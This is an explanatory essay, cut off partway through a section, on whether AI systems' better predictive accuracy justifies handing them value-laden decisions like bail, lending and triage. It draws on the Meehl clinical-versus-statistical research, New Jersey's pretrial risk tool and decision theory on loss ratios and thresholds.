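# Does superior predictive accuracy justify handing value-laden decisions to AI?

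## What does the argument from accuracy say?

Statistical formulas and, more recently, AI systems can estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime, default on a loan or die of an illness. On many such tasks, they have matched or beaten human experts for about a century. The *argument from accuracy* holds that because a system predicts outcomes better than people do, it should make the decisions that depend on those outcomes. The argument is most disputed for *value-laden decisions*, where the right answer depends on how to weigh competing goods or harms as well as on what will happen. Judges, lenders and doctors regularly make such decisions.

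In June 2017, for example, a New Jersey judge had to decide whether Hassan Travis would wait for his trial at home or in jail. Police had charged Travis with robbing a man of $25 in Newark and shooting at the man three times. Nobody was hurt, and no court had convicted Travis of anything. A court officer scored him with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that several states and many counties use. Travis got 1 out of 6, the lowest possible score, for both the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity. The officer's report still recommended against release, because the charge was first-degree robbery. The judge kept him in jail for reasons that included the violence of the offence and the motive to flee that such serious charges gave him.

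The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which also decided Travis's appeal, explains how the lowest score could come with a recommendation of jail. New Jersey measures risk with the PSA and manages it with a second document, the Decision Making Framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation. The framework reflects "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate" for particular charges. For first-degree robbery and a short list of other crimes, it recommends against release whatever the score. The court ruled that a recommendation against release based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, except where the statute already presumes detention (murder, or a crime that carries a life sentence).

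So the judge had to decide how likely Travis was to miss court or be rearrested, and how likely that must be before the state may jail someone whom the law presumes innocent. Records of past defendants help with the first question but much less with the second. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson ask whether it would be worth jailing ten people for thirty days each to prevent one armed robbery, if nobody knew which of the ten would have committed it. American constitutional law allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the person's interest in liberty, but it provides no method for weighing them. People who accept the same one-in-ten figure can still disagree about whether detention is justified, and some would say the state may never jail anyone merely to prevent a future crime.

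### The terms of a risk decision

A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is for a person. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an organisation that helps courts use the tool, lists the nine factors behind the PSA's scores, including age, earlier convictions and missed hearings. Each factor carries points, and a published table converts the point totals for missing court and for new arrests into scores from 1 to 6.

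A model's *target* is the measurable outcome that developers build it to predict. The PSA has three targets: a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because many offenders are never arrested and police sometimes arrest innocent people.

The *threshold* is the level of predicted risk above which the decision changes, here from release to jail. Once someone has set it, every case falls into one of four boxes. The numbers below describe 1,000 imaginary defendants.

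| | Would be rearrested if released (50 people) | Would not be rearrested (950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold: jail | 40 correct detentions | 95 *false positives*: jailed, but would have stayed out of trouble |
| Below the threshold: release | 10 *false negatives*: released, then rearrested | 855 correct releases |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case 50 in 1,000, or 5%. When the base rate is low, a fairly accurate system can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This imaginary system catches four-fifths of the people who would be rearrested and wrongly flags only a tenth of the others, but 95 of the 135 people in jail, about 70%, would not have been rearrested.

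If the court raises the threshold so that it jails only 55 people, 25 correctly and 30 needlessly, false negatives rise from 10 to 25. The model and its scores stay the same, but the court spares 65 people a needless stay in jail and accepts 15 more rearrests. Whether that is an improvement depends on the *loss ratio*, the harm of one false positive divided by the harm of one false negative. The higher threshold is better if the ratio is above 15/65, or about 0.23. Someone who thinks a needless detention is half as bad as a missed rearrest should want the change, while someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should oppose it. Decision theory has a formula for converting a loss ratio into a threshold, but the formula doesn't supply the ratio. Choosing the ratio is a *weighting of values*, a choice of how much each good or harm counts in the decision.

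Greater accuracy does reduce this disagreement, because it leaves fewer errors of either kind to weigh against each other. A court with perfect foresight would have no false positives and would only have to decide how much jail time each predicted crime justifies, but no existing tool is close to that accurate.

### Bail, lending and triage

Bail decisions determine where an accused person waits for trial. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* names the interests at stake as community safety, attendance at court, and liberty, which the US Supreme Court has called the norm before trial. Increasing safety and attendance can mean restricting liberty.

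A lender predicts whether an applicant will repay. Refusing risky applicants protects the lender's money and sometimes keeps applicants out of a debt that would ruin them. It also shuts out some who would have repaid, and who may have needed the loan to buy a home or start a business.

In medical triage, staff decide who gets care first when there is not enough for everyone. A model might predict death within a year or survival with treatment. Treating the sickest patients first can conflict with saving the most lives, and either aim can conflict with giving each patient an equal chance.

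### The argument in three steps

Written out, the argument from accuracy runs like this:

1. The system predicts the relevant outcomes better than people do.
2. Better predictions make better decisions.
3. Whoever decides better should decide.

Therefore the system should decide.

People have made versions of the argument from accuracy in several fields. In medicine, Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2020), reason that if AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the AI's. Cox (2026), writing about law, calls the general pattern the "Better Decision Argument". The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* traces the argument's third step to Plato's philosopher-kings and to Bentham's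 proposal to calculate pleasures and pains.

The argument gets its moral force from the flaws in human judgment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, describes it as biased and noisy. A noisy decision-maker gives different answers to similar cases for no good reason. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) points out that the judge who hears a bail case in New York City is largely whoever happened to be working in the courtroom that day. If one judge is strict and the next lenient, a defendant's liberty depends partly on the court's staffing schedule. Judges make a great many of these decisions. In 2017, New Jersey's judges held hearings on 14,016 requests for detention and granted 8,043 of them.

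Mistakenly releasing a defendant and needlessly detaining one can both harm people. In August 2025, Chicago prosecutors asked a judge to jail a man accused of hitting a social worker at a psychiatric hospital, while his public defender said he needed mental health services. The judge put him on electronic monitoring and told the prosecutors, "I can't keep everybody in jail" (Shaw Local, 2025). He is now charged with setting a passenger on fire on a train, and CBS News reports that he was still on monitoring at the time of the attack. One case cannot show whether any risk score would have flagged him as dangerous. Needless detentions rarely make the news, because a detainee who would have returned to court looks the same as one who would have fled, but they can still lead someone to lose a job or a home. If a system could reduce both kinds of error, leaving the decision to humans would also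 harm people, and defenders of human judgment would owe them an explanation.

### Where the objections land

Critics of step 1 ask what the system is better *at*. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences and ask whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the model suits it. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) adds that "better" in these comparisons means better on average, by a measure fixed in advance, on questions with a short list of possible answers. Under those rules, Recht argues, statistics beats intuition almost by definition, and a doctor or judge gets no credit for a benefit that the measure leaves out. How much this matters depends on what the system predicts. A missed hearing is close to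 what a bail court cares about, whereas an arrest is a rougher measure of danger to the public.

Step 2 leaves out the loss ratio. A system can get every probability right and still apply an indefensible threshold. It may also serve too few goals. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about racial equity, or about violent crime in particular, when the algorithm predicts only one overall outcome. Another difficulty, according to Cox, is that engineers usually have to fix a machine's objectives when they build it, which can rule out the sensible response to uncertainty about what those objectives should be. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, relying on what can be counted, so automation changes the nature of the decision.

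Defenders of step 2 have a good reply to part of this. If a system ranks defendants by risk more accurately than judges do, a court can jail the same number of people with fewer missed hearings, or jail fewer people with no increase in missed hearings. People who care mostly about safety and people who care mostly about liberty could both welcome that, provided the outcome the system predicts covers what they care about. This is a reason to use the more accurate ranking, but it gives no reason to let the system choose the level of risk at which defendants are jailed.

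Someone can accept everything so far and still object to step 3. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that even an AI that could flawlessly carry out any task once people had specified the goal would lack rightful authority to decide whose interests should count. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) holds that some government decisions are legitimate only if a human with authority takes part in making them, because an algorithm cannot bear responsibility. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), even a correct decision looks arbitrary when nobody can give an intelligible reason for it, and the public also needs to be able to identify who made it and have a real chance to get it reviewed. Administrative law provides a precedent, since it sharply limits government agencies even where they know more than Congress and the courts, as *(When) Should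 We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) observes.

People already give decisions to agents who do not fully share their priorities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of doctors, who spend less time thinking about a case than the patient would like but are competent enough to make up for it. The comparison applies less well to bail, because a defendant cannot refuse the judge the way a patient can usually refuse treatment. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* also acknowledges a strong objection to its own position, which is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. If so, some of the demands for reasons and review support using the algorithm.

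### Three degrees of delegation

How much the argument has to prove depends on how much authority people would hand over.

In the mildest arrangement, the system advises and a person decides. Courts use the PSA this way, and Kleinberg and colleagues expect the same for their own algorithm. They state that their figures are not meant to suggest that algorithms should make bail decisions. Advice can still carry weight, since a New Jersey judge who departs from the recommendation must explain why. The judge in Jonathan Mercedes's case, which the state's Supreme Court decided together with Travis's, departed from the recommendation after noticing that a "pending charge" had raised Mercedes's scores. The Supreme Court agreed that the charge should not have counted, but found fault with other parts of the judge's reasoning.

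A stronger form lets the system decide unless someone overrules it. For example, a lender's software might refuse an application, and an employee might reverse the refusal if the applicant complains. The system's threshold determines the outcome whenever nobody steps in.

Finally, the system may decide alone, with no person looking at the case before the decision takes effect. People can still influence the result beforehand by choosing the target and the threshold. Some would say this is enough, because a decision made under rules people wrote is a human decision.

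These degrees describe who handles the individual case, not who weighs the values. A legislature could set the loss ratio in public and leave a system to apply it on its own. Even when a system only advises, its recommendation can include a weighting of values. In Travis's case, the judge made the final decision, but the advice already included a choice about how much risk to tolerate from people charged with robbery.

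## How often do formulas and AI systems predict better than people?

All three degrees of delegation depend on the first step of the argument from accuracy, the claim that the system predicts better than people do. Researchers have tested that claim since the 1920s. In the largest set of comparisons, which covers 136 studies, formulas clearly beat people in about half, people clearly beat formulas in eight, and the rest were close to a tie.

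### Burgess and Meehl

Tests of predictive formulas began with parole in the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men whom Illinois had released from prison early to see whether facts on file could have predicted who would fail on parole. He chose 21 facts, including the type of crime, the length of the sentence, the man's age and his father's nationality, and scored each man by how many counted in his favour. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points failed, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

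Illinois began using the method in 1933. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, describes the tables that three of the state's prisons used. The one at Joliet sorted 1,000 past cases into nine groups, with violation rates from 1.5% to 76%. The parole board received a statement of each applicant's odds. Married men with steady work and no earlier convictions did well on parole, and Burgess remarked that the statistics nearly always confirmed common sense.

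If the factors were common sense, experts might have weighed them just as well in their heads. Prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the men would do. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the comparison that the psychologist Paul Meehl later drew from Burgess's report:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
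|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 76% | 69% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists were somewhat better than the score at picking the men who would succeed and much worse at picking those who would fail. They could also call a case doubtful, and nobody knows how many they set aside, whereas the score gave a prediction for every man.

Accounts of this contest differ. Recht counts ten or more points as a prediction of success, and reports that the score was right in 86% of its predictions of success and 51% of its predictions of failure. That would match or beat both psychiatrists on both measures. His figures may differ from Meehl's because of the cut-off, since a stricter test for predicting success makes those predictions more reliable and predictions of failure less reliable. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal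 (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give the number of parolees as 3,000, where Meehl had written 1,000, and mention three psychiatrists. No psychiatrist beats the score at predicting both success and failure in any of these versions.

Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered this study and others like it. Meehl distinguished the kind of information used from the way it is combined. A nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula just as a test score can. He compared *clinical judgment*, in which a person thinks the facts over and reaches a conclusion, with *mechanical prediction*, in which a fixed rule combines them.

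Some of the comparisons were close. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin had counsellors at the University of Minnesota predict the first-quarter grades of 162 new students. The counsellors interviewed each student and read test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's life. A clerk put only high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. For the women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades, and the equation's had 0.70 (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). For the men, the equation did better, with 0.45 against 0.35. Meehl judged in 1954 that the methods did not differ significantly, although Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant.

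In other comparisons, the formula was far more accurate. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study by Wittman that compared a 30-item scale with the judgment of a hospital's psychiatrists in predicting how 343 adults with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The items ranged from how long the psychosis had lasted to whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for about 90% and the psychiatrists for about 52%. Among those who did not improve, the scale was right for 85% and the psychiatrists for 49%. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which probably helped the psychiatrists' score. Many of the items were themselves psychiatric impressions, so the same sort of impressions led to better predictions when a formula combined them than when psychiatrists did so in their heads.

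Meehl had 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl say the exception should have counted as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from the result. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some reports gave little information about how skilled their clinicians were. Some studies tested an equation on the same people whose data had produced it, which makes the equation look more accurate than it is.

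### Wins, ties and losses

Far more studies followed. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the 136 that met their criteria and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The outcomes included medical diagnoses, parole violations and bankruptcies, and the human judges ranged from novices to highly trained medical specialists.

Grove and Meehl, who describe the same analysis, explain that a win required a margin about as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. (Recht puts the cut-off at about five points, which is too low.) A formula that was right 58% of the time would therefore only tie with a clinician who was right half the time, so the many ties include some real differences in both directions. Depending on which of several methods of analysis they used, Grove and colleagues found a substantial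 advantage for mechanical prediction in 33% to 47% of the studies.

In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. A main goal of the analysis was to identify fields where people might predict better, but the eight studies in which clinicians did so had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' training and experience made almost no difference to how accurate they were compared with the formula.

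A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered predictions by mental health practitioners. In its strictest sample, of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners.

Newer evidence from medicine is much less favourable to formulas. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and published models predicted what would happen to patients. It compared how well they ranked patients by risk, using a statistic called the AUC. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher risk to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors.

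| | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | People better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl, health and behaviour | 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, mental health, as Recht reports them | 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues, patients' outcomes | 124 measurements | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows use different definitions of a tie, so they are only roughly comparable, but the last row differs too much from the others to ignore. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of their 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, which makes the result uncertain but doesn't indicate the direction of any error. Doctors may also notice things at the bedside that are not in a model's data. Some of the models may have been out of date, because according to Recht, medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value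 within years.

The models' one remaining advantage was *calibration*, which was better than the doctors' in the four studies that compared it. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A correct ranking is enough to tell which patients are in more danger, but a hospital that wants to act whenever the risk passes 20% also needs the risk estimates to be accurate.

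The record supports a strong but limited version of step 1. A carefully built formula will usually predict at least as well as the people who now make the prediction, and often better. But a court or hospital can't assume that the particular tool it has bought is that accurate.

### Why formulas tend to win

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (*Science*, 1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl gave several reasons for the pattern. The simplest is that a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same facts. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had shown in 1970 how much this consistency matters by fitting formulas to the past judgments of individual clinicians. Each formula only applied the clinician's own habits consistently, yet it usually predicted slightly better than the clinician did.

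People also have trouble combining facts, even facts they have observed well. In one study described in Meehl's book, skilled readers of social work files rated various factors from first interviews. In a new sample of 47 cases, a crude index built from those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress. When the same readers predicted that progress directly, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

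A formula can predict well without exact weights for each factor. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared expert judgments with formulas that gave every factor equal weight, as Burgess had, and with formulas whose weights had the right sign but were otherwise random. On average, both kinds matched or beat the experts. Well-chosen weights still help a little, and Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did better than plain sums. But most of the benefit comes from picking sensible factors (which experts can do), knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and adding them up consistently.

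The third reason is that people often get poor feedback on their predictions. They improve by finding out which ones were wrong, but in many jobs that information arrives late, selectively or not at all. Burgess observed that newspapers always featured crimes committed by men on parole and never covered the men who went straight. A parole board that learned from the papers would greatly overestimate the danger of parole. Someone building a prediction table has to count both successes and failures, at least among the people whose outcomes were recorded.

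### The broken leg

Clinicians often object that they notice things a formula leaves out. Psychologists call Meehl's example of this the broken-leg case. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so anyone would abandon the 84% estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because too few people in the data had one. Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a good share of cases.

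Grove and Meehl reply with a hypothetical case in which a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and disagree about 200. They are both right or both wrong about the other 800, so the clinician would be more accurate overall if he or she were right in most of the disagreements. Since clinicians are almost never more accurate overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. That follows for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. For the many near-ties, the reasoning shows only that the good departures and the bad ones roughly cancel out.

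According to Grove and Meehl, people are right about the professor because they can be nearly certain both that he is wearing a hip cast and how it will affect his plans for the evening. People are often wrong in other cases, where they lack this certainty. For example, a parole board member may sense that a prisoner has truly changed, but the change is hard to verify, and nobody has established how strongly such a change predicts behaviour.

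Grove and Meehl also point out a complication that helps the clinicians. Many disagreements come from ordinary inconsistency rather than special facts. Suppose 30 of the 200 disagreements involve a real broken leg, and the clinician is right about 25 of them. In the other 170, the clinician has weighed the usual facts differently and is right about 70. The clinician is then right in 95 of the 200 cases and the formula in 105. Someone who followed the formula everywhere except in the 30 broken-leg cases would be right in 125.

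This suggests that people should override a formula rarely, and only for a fact that is both plain and powerful. But in 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether people can stick to such a policy. An earlier experiment by Melton, described in Meehl's book, gives mixed evidence about a looser arrangement. Melton had 14 counsellors predict the grades of 543 students. When counsellors knew an equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was only borderline significant. Seeing the prediction still brought the weaker counsellors up to the level of the better ones.

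### Is the contest rigged?

Recht accepts the record of statistical prediction against human judgement but argues that the comparisons are set up in ways that favour statistics. They allow only a short list of possible outcomes, use only machine-readable information, require the same prediction for everyone with the same information, and judge predictions by their average performance.

Under those conditions a few lines of algebra identify the best possible forecast. Take the *Brier score*, a common measure for probability forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the forecast *p* and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Now consider all the people who look identical in the data, and suppose that a fraction *q* of them have the outcome. If a forecaster gives every one of them the probability *p*, the average score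 is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the rate at which the outcome occurs in that group, which is a statistic. If the rate is 30%, a forecast of 30% for everyone scores 0.21. A clinician who imagines differences within the group, and gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, scores 0.25. Other scoring rules may favour a different forecast, but Recht shows that the best one depends only on the group's rate and the rule. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that once people agree on a measure, it determines the best procedure.

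If statistics wins by definition, a century of experiments might seem to have discovered nothing. That would go too far, for two reasons.

Forecasters don't know the group rates beforehand, so they have to estimate them from past cases and hope that the future resembles the past. With 21 yes-or-no factors there are more than two million possible combinations, but Burgess had at most 3,000 parolees, so almost every combination had no cases. His simple count was a rough substitute for the ideal table, which would list the rate for every combination. The algebra doesn't guarantee that a rough substitute will predict better than a psychiatrist.

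The proof also assumes that both sides have the same information, but in most of the experiments the clinicians had more. Extra information can make a clinician more accurate than the table. If the clinician's two halves really did have rates of 10% and 50%, the clinician would score 0.17 and beat the table's 0.21. Clinicians had this opportunity in many studies but seldom managed to use it. We could not have derived that from the algebra, so Meehl's finding is still an empirical discovery about people.

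Recht's analysis is more useful for showing where the finding applies. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Using a formula also requires someone to decide what to observe and to record it properly. If the population changes, past rates become misleading, which is why technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems.

Some critics reject the use of averages altogether. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Grove and Meehl reply with a story in which a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One has a single live round and the other has five. The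 choice of revolver clearly matters, even though the prisoner will play only once and there is no average to consider. This is a strong defence of using rates to predict. No parole board knows all the causes, though Allport may be right that such knowledge would remove the uncertainty.

### Diagnosis and forecasting in 2026

Some of the limits Recht describes apply less to newer AI systems. Language models can read a patient's records directly, whereas a points score works only after someone has converted the patient's information into numbers. Some of these systems also gather their own information and can handle questions with far more than two possible answers.

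*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases until they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with access to reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

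Those gaps are much wider than the ten-point margin that counted as a win in the older studies. The choice of opponents explains some of the first gap, since a generalist faced with one of the journal's puzzles would normally call in a specialist. That explanation is weaker for the emergency cases, where the system still led by 33 points. Because the cases were simulated, though, the study could not test what a doctor learns by examining a patient in person, which may be one reason doctors did better in the review by Colunga-Lozano and colleagues.

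Forecasting contests ask about events that have not happened yet, so no one can look up the answers. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Professional forecasters are tougher opponents. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

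Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if it gave exactly reproducible results. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so it may lack some of the consistency that gave the formulas in Meehl's studies an advantage over people. A new AI system's accuracy has to be shown by its own results, not inferred from the success of Burgess's points score.

In all of these contests, from Burgess's to Wilson's, researchers could check the outcome and score both sides by the same measure. The parolee broke the rules or kept them, the student's grades arrived at the end of the quarter, and the forecast event happened or did not. Researchers could also compare an algorithm with New York's judges at predicting whether a defendant would miss a hearing, though they first had to account for the defendants whom the judges had jailed, who had no chance to miss one.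 But no later event will show whether it is right to jail ten people to prevent one robbery, so answers to that question can't be scored in this way.

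## When does a better prediction lead to a better decision?

Step 2 of the argument from accuracy is that better predictions make better decisions. Once someone has chosen a loss ratio, we can use decision theory to derive a threshold from it and then check whether the more accurate system does less harm.

### From a loss ratio to a threshold

Let the harm of one false negative count as 1, so that the harm of one false positive is the loss ratio, *r*. Suppose that a person has a probability *p* of the bad outcome, and that intervening would certainly prevent it. Intervening is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*r*. Holding back leads to a missed case with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *p*. Intervening does less harm when (1 − *p*)*r* is smaller than *p*, which rearranges to

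*p* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

The right-hand side is the threshold.

| Loss ratio | What it means | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | A missed case is nine times as bad as a needless intervention | 10% |
| 1 | The two errors are equally bad | 50% |
| 2 | A needless intervention is twice as bad as a missed case | 67% |

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment and describes the ratio as typically subjective, since it varies among clinicians and among patients. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from a threshold. Anyone willing to jail ten people to prevent one armed robbery is using a threshold of 10% or lower, and so treats a needless detention as at most a ninth as bad as a robbery.

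The formula works only if the risks are well calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. A man with a 40% risk hears that his risk is 4% and skips a biopsy he should have had.

### A more accurate system that does more harm

Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 would have the bad outcome. System A misses 100 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the others, so it classifies 86% of people correctly. Decision-maker B, who might be a doctor or a judge, misses only 40 but wrongly flags 160, and so classifies 80% correctly.

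If a missed case counts as one unit of harm, A's errors do 100 + 40*r* units and B's do 40 + 160*r*, so B does less harm whenever the loss ratio *r* is below one half. At a ratio of 1/9, A does 104 units of harm and B does 58. Flagging all 1,000 people would do 89, so at that ratio A is worse than a rule that makes no predictions and is right about only 20% of people.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts every error equally, which amounts to a loss ratio of 1. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical traditions reject. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure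 for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. The AUC was most common at the third, a conference on health.

B's extra errors need not come from poor judgment. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Their estimates suggest that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists therefore sensibly use a lower threshold for diagnosis. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. An error count therefore reflects both how well people predict and how they weigh the two kinds of error. A system can look better than a doctor just because the person comparing them weighs those errors differently from the doctor.

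### Moving the threshold

Someone defending A would reply that its threshold for flagging people is too high for a case where misses matter so much. If so, the hospital should lower it. Whether A is then the better choice depends on how many more people it wrongly flags.

In the good case, A's misses fall to 40 and it wrongly flags 120 people. It then has as many misses as B but fewer false positives, so it does less harm than B at every loss ratio. However, its accuracy has fallen from 86% to 84%, so a hospital that chose the threshold by accuracy would not have changed it.

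In the bad case, reducing misses to 40 means wrongly flagging 220 people. B still does less harm than A at either of A's thresholds when *r* is below one half, but if *r* is below 1/16, flagging everyone does less harm than using A or B. Thresholds between A's two might narrow the range in which B does less harm than A.

| Loss ratio | A, original threshold | B | A lowered, good case | A lowered, bad case |
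|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 104 | 58 | 53 | 64 |
| 1/2 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 140 | 200 | 160 | 260 |
| 2 | 180 | 360 | 280 | 480 |

In the bad case, which of the two is the better predictor depends on what the prediction is for. B is better for people who worry mostly about missed cases, and A for people who worry mostly about needless interventions.

### When a predictor is better for everyone

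The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general condition in the early 1950s. In his ordering, one source of information *dominates* another if it is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the decision-maker values. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives two simple cases. Adding noise to a signal makes it less informative, and learning two facts is more informative than learning one of them.

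For yes-or-no outcomes, a graph called the ROC curve shows whether one system dominates another. Each threshold gives one point. Its height is the share of true cases that the system catches, and its distance to the right is the share of other people whom the system wrongly flags. At its original threshold, A catches 50% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. B catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%. Lowering A's threshold moves it up and to the right along its curve. In the good case, A wrongly flags 15% when it catches 80%, so its curve passes above B's point. In the bad case, A wrongly flags 27.5% when it catches 80%, so its curve passes below B's point.

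*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) extends this to two systems that each have a full curve. If one curve lies entirely above the other, the system with the higher curve gives better results under any weighting, as long as correct classifications are worth more than errors. If the curves cross, no such general conclusion follows. Blackwell's ordering therefore leaves many pairs of systems unranked, and *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) adds that the ordering covers only perfectly calibrated predictors. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that the lack of a universal ranking is correct, because changing the treatment threshold can change which information is worth more.

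Researchers often want a single number anyway, usually the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC can hide the fact that two systems' curves cross, and *The VOROS* (2024) notes that the system with the larger area can do much more total harm through its errors. Flores and colleagues explain that the AUC averages harm over many thresholds, but the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. As the statistician David Hand pointed out in 2009, the weight given to a missed cancer then effectively depends on the model being evaluated.

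The Brier score also averages the harm over thresholds, but it gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. Critics in medicine object that no doctor would use some of these thresholds. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

Dominance alone doesn't guarantee a good decision, because someone still has to set the threshold to match the weighting. In the earlier case where A's curve lies above B's, a hospital with a loss ratio of 1/9 could cut its harm from 58 to 53 by replacing B with A at the lower threshold, but using A at the original threshold would raise the harm to 104.

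A system can also improve decisions by being consistent, even if it has no better information than the people it replaces. Suppose two doctors predict exactly as well as A does in the good case, but one uses A's original threshold and the other uses the lower one. If each sees a random half of the 1,000 patients, together they miss 70 true cases and wrongly flag 80 people. ROC curves normally bulge upwards, so a single threshold in between might miss the same 70 and wrongly flag only 65. That does less harm at any loss ratio, which is a reason to delegate. But this applies only if the doctors have no good reason to use different thresholds. If one doctor's patients dread surgery and the other's dread cancer, both thresholds may be right.

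### Net benefit

In medicine, a common way to compare systems without fixing one loss ratio comes from *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and a colleague, Elkin. For a group of *N* patients, the method calculates the *net benefit* of a system at each loss ratio:

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − *r* × (false positives / *N*).

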